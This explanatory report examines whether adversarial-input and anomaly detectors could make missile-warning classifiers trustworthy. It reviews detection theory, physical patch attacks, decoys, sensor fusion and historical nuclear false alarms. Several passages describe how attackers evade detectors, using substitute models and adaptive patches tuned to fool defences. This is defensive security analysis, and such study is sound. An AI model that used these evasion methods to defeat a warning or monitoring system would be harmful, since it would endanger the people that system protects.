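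*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) is the closest of these to detect-and-defer, since it proposes passing flagged inputs to an expert, either a person or another machine-learning system. It also tests its detector against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector missed up to 19% of altered photographs and flagged up to 20% of ordinary ones, and the classifier mislabelled 5%, which leaves at least 56% handled correctly. On digits, the paper allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could flag without also flagging ordinary 8s. The reported miss rate of 5% or less therefore suggests that the attack was too weak.

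A detector can pass this check and still fail. The detector that measured how random noise shifted the classifier's scores made a claim modest enough to be plausible, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The best evidence that the factor of two is a real gain comes from certified defences, whose designers prove how much change they withstand. One certified classifier handled 39% of CIFAR-10 photographs against changes of 4 steps per pixel, and a certified detector handled 37% against changes of 8. When the changes were twice as large, the classifier handled 33% and the detector 32%. If an attacker needed to make twice as much change, a rocket motor might not be able to produce the disguise, but the percentages are low and come from small photographs.

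*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) takes computing time into account. It studies an attacker with quadratically more time than the defender, so a defender with a million steps faces an attacker with about a trillion. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, every classification task that a machine can learn has either an attack that fools all such defenders or a working defence. The result does not show which holds for sorting missile tracks.

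Tramèr's theorem applies only if an altered input has an original nearby. A disguised version of a known missile has one, the track it would have made without the disguise, but a new type of missile does not. Some alterations also have no suitable measure of size. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, which overwrite one area of a picture. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, a measure that violates the triangle inequality. Blotting out one stretch of a track would pose the same problem.

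### Guarantees for a whole batch

In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), adversarial inputs need not be close to legitimate ones. The attacker knows the classifier and can put any inputs into the test data. To compensate, the learner can abstain, and it sees the entire unlabelled test set before deciding which inputs to label.

The learner needs both advantages. If it could not abstain, the attacker could submit inputs so unlike the training data that nobody could infer their labels. If it could not see the test set, the attacker could find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times.

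Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for a second rule that agrees with it on all the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no remaining rule disagrees on more than a chosen share of the test set. For example, suppose every harmless track in the training data is dimmer than 40 and every missile is brighter than 60. The classifier sets its border at 50, but a border at 41 would fit the training data equally well. If a large part of the test set lies between 41 and 50, the two borders give different answers for those tracks, so Rejectron abstains on them.

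The guarantee holds because the correct rule is among those Rejectron searches and fits the training data perfectly. If the classifier mislabelled more than the chosen share of the test inputs it kept, the correct rule would disagree with it on all the mislabelled inputs, so the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it is unlikely to abstain on many new ordinary inputs.

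With n training inputs and n test inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that neither the share of test inputs mislabelled nor the share of ordinary inputs rejected exceeds

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. A single brightness border has a VC dimension of 1. The limit is 5.9% if d is 10, δ is 1% and n is 100,000, which is roughly the number of tracks in the False Track Reduction study.

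Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of Rejectron on handwritten letters. An attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each, with one pixel slightly changed in every copy. An earlier method that could abstain but did not look at the test set had an error rate of 77% on a mixture of these copies and ordinary letters. The simplified Rejectron had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters, because thousands of near-identical copies are easy to spot.

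Rejectron, like the batch test that Zhou and colleagues developed, suits missile warning poorly because tracks arrive one at a time. At 6,500 tracks a month, a batch of 100,000 would take more than 15 months to collect. In the brightness example, one disguised missile with a brightness of 45 among thousands of ordinary tracks would not create enough disagreement for Rejectron to abstain, so the missile would keep its "harmless" label. Rejectron's guarantee would still hold, since it allows up to 5,900 errors in 100,000 test inputs.

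Rejectron needs no labelled attacks for training, but it assumes that one rule from a known set labels both the archive and the attacks correctly. Engineers cannot check this assumption because the archive contains no real attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the assumption fails and even the best rule may be wrong on a share η of the inputs, no learner can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate will both be below √(η/8). For η = 0.1%, that is about 1.1%.

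### One input at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a batch, which they considered unrealistic in many applications. In their model, inputs arrive one by one. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed source, and an attacker may insert any number of others among them. The learner labels each input or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every mistake counts against the learner, as does every abstention on an ordinary input, but abstentions on inserted inputs do not.

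Goel and colleagues call recognising a single inserted input "nearly impossible". Their learner avoids the problem by checking whether the rules that still fit the past data agree about the new input. It predicts when the answer is fairly certain or when a mistake would be very informative.

In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settled how well such a learner can do. If it knows exactly how often each kind of ordinary input occurs, it can keep its mistakes over T inputs below

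d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3),

with at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs on average. With d = 10 and T = 100,000, that is about 400 mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts. If the learner does not know the ordinary source, it has to trade mistakes against abstentions. Balancing the two gives a number of each that grows with √(dT), which is 1,000 in this example before constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no learner can do substantially better.

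This model fits missile warning better than the batch model because it handles a single track as it arrives. But the learner improves by making mistakes. The formula contains log(4/3) because each mistake cuts a measure of the remaining uncertainty to at most three quarters of its previous value. Learning from mistakes is reasonable in the example that Blanchard and colleagues use, a processor that guesses which instructions it will need next and loses a little time when it guesses wrong. A warning system could also learn from mistakes on foreign test launches. But an opponent who saved a disguise for a real attack would cause the first informative mistake during that attack, and the theorem allows hundreds of mistakes.

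The assumption that the ordinary source is known is also doubtful, because a new satellite or a change of season alters the mix of ordinary tracks. The learner must also find out the correct label of each track it labels, but analysts may never determine what caused an odd infrared reading.

### The cost of abstaining on small changes

All of these results assign no penalty to abstaining on an altered input, whereas Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty that is highest for an unaltered input and falls or stays the same as the change gets larger. If a self-driving car refuses to read a speed-limit sign with a faint smudge, a person has to step in unnecessarily. Refusing is sensible if someone has painted over most of the sign.

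A test that doesn't penalize abstaining on altered inputs can hide how easily an attacker can make a system abstain. One earlier system for handwritten digits handled 75.5% of them correctly under attack and rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, some change a twentieth of the size the designers wanted the system to withstand made it abstain.

Chen and colleagues then work out how much abstention can help when it is free only for large changes. Suppose an attacker can change a track by up to 10 units. The system must label it correctly after changes of up to 5, and may abstain after larger ones. Take a classifier that never abstains, and make it abstain on everything within 2.5 units of the border between "missile" and "harmless". There are two ways for this system to fail on a track that the classifier would label correctly without an attack:

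- A change of at most 5 moves the track into the zone of abstention. The original must then have been within 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 units of the border.
- A change of at most 10 gives the track a wrong label. The altered track must be more than 2.5 units past the border, so the original was within 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 units of it.

The system therefore succeeds whenever the classifier alone could withstand changes of 7.5 units, rather than the 10 otherwise required. If abstaining carried no penalty for any change, widening the zone to 5 units would reduce the requirement to 5, which is Tramèr's factor of two. Chen and colleagues prove that for some data no system can do better than this.

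The paper also presents a practical system based on this idea. On CIFAR-10 under strong adaptive attacks, the system reduced the combined loss from wrong labels and penalized abstentions by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

This approach judges each input separately, so it does not matter that tracks arrive one at a time. The lack of real attack examples is a problem, because the designers need to know how far an opponent could shift a track and in what respects. They can choose a limit for photographs, such as a change of 8 steps in each pixel's value, but for missile tracks they would have to estimate the limit from the physics of rocket motors, with no real disguised launches to check the estimate against.

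The falling penalty is also a poor fit for a warning crew. Chen and colleagues assume that the penalty for abstaining should fall as the change to the input grows, because heavily altered inputs are harder for the classifier. But a heavily disguised launch may also be the hardest for the crew to recognise, in which case handing it over would not make a correct answer much more likely.

### Can a machine learn what is unfamiliar?

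Out-of-distribution inputs need a different theory, because there may be no attacker and no original input that was altered. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a detector trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance as that data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC, a threshold-free measure of detection quality, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

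Detecting an attack is not easier in principle than classifying correctly under attack if ordinary and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of ordinary tracks and 50% of unfamiliar ones have a brightness near 5. If 1% of all tracks are unfamiliar, ordinary tracks near 5 make up 9.9% of the total and unfamiliar ones 0.5%, so the detector should accept tracks there. If half of all tracks are unfamiliar, the shares are 5% and 25%, and it should flag them. The training data contain only ordinary tracks, so collecting more of them will never show how common unfamiliar tracks are.

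Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with ordinary ones. Any finite archive leaves gaps between its examples, and a track in a gap could be either an ordinary one not yet recorded or something new. For standard neural networks in this setting, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital readings are finite in number, but this helps little when there are something like 10⁵⁰ possible tracks. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

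They also find conditions under which detection is learnable. For instance, if the familiar data can come from only a finite number of sources, detection is learnable exactly when each source has a single rule that is close to the best possible against every kind of unfamiliar input. Conditions of this kind can hold when the unfamiliar images are clearly different from the familiar ones, such as textures among photographs of animals. This agrees with the experiments on photographs, in which the detectors generally missed fewer "far" images than "near" ones.

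*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a simpler condition. It confirms that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even with unlimited data. But a detector can learn to separate them if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones. The paper's general method accepts an input only if no possibility consistent with the data would make it unfamiliar, which here means accepting whatever lies within τ of a stored example. If τ is 2 and the archive holds tracks with a brightness of 10, 11 and 14, the detector accepts a new track at 15.5 and flags one at 17. It never accepts an unfamiliar track, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the archive grows. Nobody can say in advance how large the archive must be unless the familiar data stay within a region of limited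 size.

In some ways these conditions suit missile warning better than the others, since the detector judges one track at a time and needs no examples of attacks. But it does need the gap between ordinary tracks and attacks, which engineers cannot measure for attacks that nobody has recorded. A new missile that burns much like an old one might leave hardly any gap. An opponent who knows about the detector would try to close any gap, as Balachandran's attack did by moving unfamiliar inputs towards ordinary ones. If the disguised track ends up within τ of a stored harmless track, the detector accepts it.

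## Do the laboratory results apply to missile-warning sensors?

In almost all the attacks in the experiments above, the attacker had a copy of the model and controlled every pixel. Someone trying to disguise a launch would start with neither advantage. The classifier and its training archive are secret, the disguise has to work through a real motor or fire, and the attacker can't try it on the warning system and see how it is classified. More than one kind of sensor may also observe the missile. But a state has resources that university researchers lack, including spies, its own satellites and years to prepare. No public experiment tests an attacker with these resources against a warning classifier, so the evidence has to come from cars, pedestrian cameras and missile defence.

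### Attacks on systems that nobody can inspect

The best evidence that secrecy and physical conditions protect a system from attack comes from cars that read road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced published attacks that use printed stickers to hide stop signs and speed limits from a camera. They prepared the stickers on publicly available models, as substitutes for the closed software in four popular cars, and then tested them on those cars. The stickers worked in 2 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

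The other two combinations worked every time. Secrecy usually stopped a sticker prepared on another model, but where it failed it gave no protection, and the attacker could not have known beforehand which case applied. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial input will fool an unseen model. That uncertainty might discourage a state whose whole plan depends on an undetected first strike, but it would matter much less to one that had already decided to fire and regarded the disguise as a bonus.

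Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to memory. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If the camera gets ten independent chances, a sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time would hide it on all ten only about 35% of the time, while a fake sign that fools the camera 10% of the time would be detected at least once about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks that had appeared to succeed 50% to 90% of the time had success rates of 6.6% or less, even if the attacker knew the model.

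A warning system could adopt the same rule and never discard a track that the classifier has once labelled a missile. The disguise would then have to hold for the whole burn. The rule would also cause more false alarms, since a harmless track would stay on the screen if the classifier labelled it a missile even once. The gain would be smaller than calculated, because a disguise built into a motor affects every scan in much the same way, so the ten chances to detect the missile would not be independent.

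### What a state could bring

A classifier stays secret only as long as the people and companies that build the system keep it secret. In 2025 a US judge sentenced an engineer to 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from a Los Angeles-area company. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, reports in *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* that the engineer copied more than 3,600 files in under a month, including blueprints of infrared sensors for satellites that detect nuclear missile launches. In the announcement, prosecutors did not say that a foreign government received the files, but they described a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. The blueprints describe a sensor, not a classifier, but someone who knows what the sensor records can build a much more realistic imitation of the classifier's inputs.

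Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that an attacker's substitute model must be trained on data that closely resembles the target's. Russia and China have their own infrared warning satellites, which can record Russian and Chinese launches and the same kinds of solar glare that confuse American satellites. Carlini and Wagner trained their substitute on data from the same collection as the target's, which is about the best an attacker could hope for.

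Infrared experiments suggest that an attack's success can depend on how closely the pictures it is tested on resemble those used to prepare it. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a patch that misleads software that combines ordinary and infrared pictures of vehicles. Patches prepared on one model succeeded 59% to 91% of the time against two others when all the tests used the same collection of pictures. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports tests on the same model with different pictures. A patch that hid pedestrians from one infrared detector 62% of the time on the original collection succeeded 77% of the time on a second collection, but only 34% on a third with more varied weather and recording conditions. Against another detector, its success on the third collection was 18%.

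In these tests, changing the recording conditions could protect the target more than changing the model did. A foreign satellite with a different orbit, scan rate and set of wavelengths would produce data more like the third collection, which favours the defender. Stolen blueprints would reduce that advantage, as would a disguise that relies on something every infrared sensor records. *AirflowAttack* (2026) takes this approach with a single pattern resembling moving warm air. It tunes the pattern on a substitute model, then adds it unchanged to infrared pictures for models the attacker has never accessed. The paper attributes the attack's success partly to many infrared models having learned to associate such patterns with the weather.

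Years of preparation help both sides. A missile whose motor is designed to disguise it may stay in service for decades, while the Space Force can retrain its classifier at any time. Retraining defeats the disguise only if the new classifier makes different mistakes. Attacks carry over easily between models trained on similar data, which suggests that the new classifier would often make the same mistakes.

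### Detectors against physical disguises

Attackers can print adversarial patches and wear them or stick them on objects. The attacker controls only the patch but can make it look like anything, which makes it more like a physical disguise than faint changes to every pixel are. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images. It used 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods, mostly to hide people from 11 programs that find people in pictures. Most of the defences try to find and remove the patch before the program looks for people.

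The main measure is average precision, which combines the share of people a program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100, and the undefended programs averaged 31. The table shows six defences, and the lowest score is for the worst combination of patch and program.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary pictures | 77 | 56 |
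| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 76 | 47 |
| PAD | Regions that do not fit their surroundings | 76 | 41 |
| SAC | Patches like those in its training data | 61 | 21 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 57 | 6 |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike ordinary pictures | 56 | 12 |

These patches targeted only the programs that find people. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches to beat the defences too, the new patches got past many of them and beat SAC easily. Zmask and DIFFender resisted better, but they had been among the weakest against the original patches. Only PAD combined a high score with resistance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex model, which makes it hard to calculate how to change a patch to beat it. Several earlier defences had resisted attack for a similar reason until someone found a better way to do the calculation.

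PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture. In another test, with printed patches and a phone camera, it did worse than many other defences because it often mistook people for patches. A warning detector with the same fault would flag real missiles as suspect.

The phone test also showed that physical attacks weaken with distance. The undefended programs' score rose from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres. This weakening probably does not carry over to missile warning, where a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away records a track as a point of changing brightness. Distance blurs a printed pattern but largely preserves the rise and fall of a motor's heat.

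Patches that looked like natural pictures were weaker attacks, but the defences helped less against them. Against one such type, the undefended programs scored 73, and NutNet added only 7 points. Against a cruder and stronger type, the undefended programs scored 37, and NAPGuard added 43. More varied training data could help a great deal, but an archive without real attacks lacks that variety. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, its score against one kind of patch outside that collection rose from 4 to 71, though another defence's score rose only from 18 to 22.

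SpaNN (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) is designed to make evasion harder. A patch tends to produce dense clusters of strong responses in a network's first layer. Earlier detectors used one cut-off for what counted as strong, so an attacker could design a patch to look normal at that cut-off. SpaNN applies 20 cut-offs, from zero to 95% of the strongest response, and measures the number and spread of the clusters at each. A small second network then uses the changes in those measurements from one cut-off to the next to detect altered pictures. In tests on successful single-patch attacks not seen in training, SpaNN correctly classified 90% of pedestrian pictures and 97% of ImageNet pictures, counting both altered and ordinary ones.

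For the adaptive test, the attack program minimised

(1 − γ) × (failure to hide the object) + γ × (SpaNN's score),

where γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and made five patches for each. A patch of this type that ignores SpaNN hides something in 81% of the pedestrian pictures. As γ rose, the patch lost its power to hide people faster than SpaNN lost its ability to detect it. An attacker who got past SpaNN therefore gave up much of what the patch was for.

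This protection would be useful in a warning system. But SpaNN's designers ran the attack themselves. Its sharp cut-offs and clustering also give an attack program little gradient to follow, so a better search might do more damage. SpaNN needs retraining for each new setting, and it relies on the patch filling one region of a picture. A track from a single point of heat has no such region, and a disguise could alter the whole burn.

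### Watching for practice

Some detectors look for signs that an attack is being prepared, rather than for the finished attack. An attacker who can submit inputs to a model but cannot see inside it can make small changes to an input and watch how the model's answers change. Lee and colleagues note that such attacks can take tens of thousands of very similar inputs. Stateful detection stores past inputs so that it can identify such a series.

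This method works in two steps. It first finds runs of similar pictures by comparing randomly chosen pieces of each new picture with stored pieces of earlier ones. It then checks whether the classifier's probabilities drift over the run, using a standard statistical test for whether successive values are related. Pictures from a fixed security camera are also alike, but their probabilities should not show the steady trend of an attacker edging towards a wrong label. On ImageNet, the method caught essentially all the inputs from five attacks and flagged 6% of ordinary ones, while an earlier method, Blacklight, caught 91% and flagged 42%. The new method needed an average of about 45 inputs to recognise an attack on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10.

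In missile warning, such a detector would have almost nothing to observe, because a foreign designer can't submit tracks to the American classifier and read the labels. The designer would instead practise on a substitute model at home. Lee and colleagues treat attacks developed on substitute models as a separate type, which their method does not address.

Flight tests are a partial exception, because American satellites can observe them. If a new missile's tracks drifted from "missile" towards "harmless" over successive tests, analysts might suspect a disguise. But Lee and colleagues' method needs a run of at least 15 inputs, which would take three years to collect at the rate the US Navy tests its Trident II missile, about five flights a year. A state could also fly its tests undisguised and use the altered burn only in war, though it would then be relying on a disguise it had never tested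 in flight.

### Decoys

States were trying to fool missile-defence sensors long before the laboratory work on adversarial inputs. After a missile's motor stops, its warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes along with the spent rocket stage and anything else the missile releases. Without air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An interceptor has to pick out the warhead, a problem called midcourse discrimination. In a classified 2010 study, JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, treated ordinary rocket debris as part of the problem alongside deliberate decoys, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

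The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an independent assessment by a group of physicists, concludes that the main American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, cannot reliably separate warheads from decoys and will probably remain unreliable against all but the simplest attacks for 15 years. An attacker can make decoys look like warheads, make a warhead look like a decoy, or make every object look different. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the defender's software to do this, because the physics of how objects reflect radar and give off heat is well known.

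The group also considered how an attacker could test such countermeasures. Lookalike decoys might need flight tests, which others could observe, but a state might need only unnoticed ground tests for a balloon that encloses the warhead. A lack of open trials therefore gave the defender little protection against the balloon. In 1999, American intelligence agencies judged that Russia and China had worked on such countermeasures for decades and would probably sell them.

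Interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests after 1999. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use that difference to tell them apart. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. The agency in charge also ran simulations with its own threat models, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. Designers of machine-learning detectors made much the same mistake when they tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

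The Space Force has since accepted a missile-warning radar in Alaska that is meant to help with this problem. The U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* (December 2025) describes the radar as able to separate lethal from non-lethal objects, but gives no results against decoys. The physicists had noted that its wavelength provides less detail than the shorter-wave radars recommended in earlier studies. A 2026 conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome"*, still describes the overall system as having "yet to demonstrate reliable defense against a realistic threat".

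Decoys are an imperfect precedent for fooling a warning classifier because they work after the missile's motor stops. The classifier judges the missile while the motor is burning, when it has to lift many tonnes and gives off a bright plume for three to five minutes. A balloon can pass for a coasting warhead because neither needs thrust. Hiding or imitating a burning motor is physically much harder, and the record on decoys can't be used to estimate how much harder.

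### When two sensors disagree

Dual phenomenology, the comparison of infrared and radar reports, can serve as a detector of adversarial or unfamiliar inputs. Infrared satellites estimate a missile's speed and heading, so software can predict when and where it should rise into a radar's view. If the radar finds nothing there, or finds an object that the satellites did not report as a missile, the software can flag the disagreement for human review.

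| Infrared satellites | Ground radar | Possible reasons | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | Object on the predicted path | An attack, or a rocket with no hostile purpose | No |
| Missile | Nothing | A false infrared track, or a missile below the radar's view | Yes |
| Nothing, or a harmless event | Object on a missile-like path | A disguised launch, or a radar error | Yes |
| Nothing, or a harmless event | Nothing | An ordinary day, or a disguised missile flying low | No |

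The third row matters most because a disguise that fools both the infrared classifier and its detector does not change the radar return from a solid object.

Agreement between the two sensors is more useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the infrared sensor wrongly reports a missile for one harmless event in 1,000, and the radar would wrongly confirm one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong about one event in a million. If one event in 10,000 also has a cause that misleads both, they are both wrong about roughly 101 events in a million. The shared cause accounts for 100 of those, so reducing either sensor's independent errors would hardly help. The physicists make the same point about interceptors, noting that firing several at one warhead doesn't help if a common flaw makes them all miss.

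Research on self-driving cars shows that one attack can mislead several sensors at once. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 3D-printed object that fooled a camera and a laser scanner together in 2021, and another object used in 2024 to attack a camera, a laser scanner and a radar together. In *SoK* (2026), Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car sensors and found that few examined combined sensors and that real-world testing was limited. They also simulated an attack that sent coordinated false signals to two sensors, and the combined system accepted the resulting phantom object with high confidence.

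Missile-warning sensors are harder for an attacker to fool with a single change than a car's sensors are. A car's camera and laser scanner look at the same surface at the same moment, so one odd shape can affect both. Infrared satellites and radars observe different parts of a missile at different times, so one change may not affect both.

How engineers combine sensor data also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that feed camera and radar data into one network. Even moderate blurring of the camera picture badly degraded performance although the radar data were intact, because the networks relied mostly on the camera. Attacks on the radar had much less effect. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking whether the sensors agree. For missile warning,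 this supports making a separate judgement from each sensor's data and then comparing the judgements. A single classifier trained on both could learn to ignore the radar, and the crew would think it had two confirmations when it had one.

Shared causes of error can also arise after the sensors collect their data. If both feeds pass through one computer, a fault there can corrupt both. If radar software uses a satellite report to decide where to search, and accepts weaker signals in that area, the radar becomes more likely to confirm a false report. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can disturb radar and infrared sensors over hundreds of kilometres, though the explosion itself would be obvious. Both sensors can also correctly detect a rocket launched for a peaceful purpose, because they detect its flight and not the reason for the launch.

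## Would a detector have caught past false alarms, and would it recognise a real attack?

Sunlight, a peaceful rocket, and computer faults downstream of the sensors have all set off nuclear alarms. For two American alarms (1979 and 1980), a Soviet one (1983) and a Russian one (1995), the public record shows fairly well where the error entered and how people found it. None of these warning systems is known to have used a machine-learning classifier, so any account of what a detector would have done is hypothetical. Suppose that in each case a detector had been scoring tracks as they arrived from the sensors, which is where the Space Force wanted to put False Track Reduction.

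### Test data on the live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and the other main American command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulated missiles somehow passed into the regular warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, repeats the usual but incorrect explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

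*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, describes how officers found the error. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have picked them up were working normally and detected none, and working satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed contradictions within 60 seconds and judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the data appeared. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

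A detector on the satellite tracks would have had nothing to score, because the simulated missile data never passed through a satellite. A detector inside NORAD's computer, where the test data entered, would probably have found nothing odd if it scored tracks one at a time, because the simulation was meant to resemble a Soviet attack. One that scored the raid as a whole would have flagged it, since no archive held a record of 200 missiles in flight at once, but it would also have flagged a real raid.

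Officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensors that should have been feeding it. Software could make the same check by flagging any displayed missile that no sensor has reported, without measuring how familiar the input is. Keeping test data off the live computer would have been even simpler. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money. Afterwards it built a test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

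### A failed chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater report that officers there phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. They also report that the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre also received indications of submarine-launched missiles.

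The fault was in a multiplexer, a device that packed NORAD's finished results into messages for the other posts. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random.

Within minutes every post had concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and they differed between posts. Standing down took longer. In the timeline Budura prepared for NORAD in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), about half an hour passed between the first display of threatening missiles and the end of the threat conference. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, estimates that each of the four alarms probably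 lasted less than ten minutes, which fits the time the crews took to decide the data were wrong but not the time they took to stand down.

A detector on the sensor data could not have caught this fault, because the sensor data were fine. One at the receiving end might have given a high score to counts that jumped from 2 to 0 to 200. A simpler remedy for corrupted messages is for the sender to add up the digits and transmit the total as well. If a fault turned 000 into 200, the receiver would calculate a total of 2, which would not match the transmitted total of 0. NORAD adopted a much stronger version of this, called a cyclic redundancy check, and a program that checked each outgoing message against what had gone into the message system. These checks need no training data, and a genuine warning of 200 missiles would pass them.

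### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, Oko, watched American missile fields at a grazing angle so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the sunlit Earth. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, near the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up. According to an account on armscontrol.ru, high clouds could then have reflected sunlight that looked like a missile's plume. The computer reported a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and then four more.

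In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that the crew found no fault in the equipment or software, then looked at the picture from the sensors and saw no launch. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had ten minutes to decide. Petrov later said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Podvig writes that the alarm had probably gone up the whole chain automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment, although in the popular version Petrov kept it from his superiors. He adds that the higher posts would probably have recognised it as false anyway.

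A detector would have had its best chance with the September 1983 false alarm. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the error arose in the sensor data, which the software processed wrongly because of difficult lighting. Oko had formally entered service only in December 1982, and Forden thinks the sun, satellite and US missile fields may have lined up this way for the first time since then. If so, nine months of archived data would have contained nothing like it. A flag sent up the chain with the automatic alarm would have given every command post reason to doubt the alarm before Petrov had finished his checks.

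Whether the detector would have raised that flag depends on what it measured. If it measured only brightness at the satellite's chosen wavelength, a reflection as bright as a plume might have scored as an ordinary plume. Adding the angle between the sun and the satellite's line of sight would have made the input look unfamiliar, because no earlier track would have had such an angle. But a real launch from Montana at that moment would have had the same angle and received the same flag. The flag would therefore have been evidence that the satellite was unreliable just then, not that the launch was false. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union put later satellites in a different orbit so that at least one would always have a glint-free view.

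Even without the glint, a real attack from Montana would have been unfamiliar. The United States test-fires its Minuteman missiles from California, so a Soviet archive would have held few launches, if any, from the fields Oko monitored.

### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain why a Russian radar could have mistaken it for a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The spent third stage coasted into the radar's view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage had roughly the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at a similar point. The rocket was flying away from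 Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion on that path could have blinded the radar before a larger attack.

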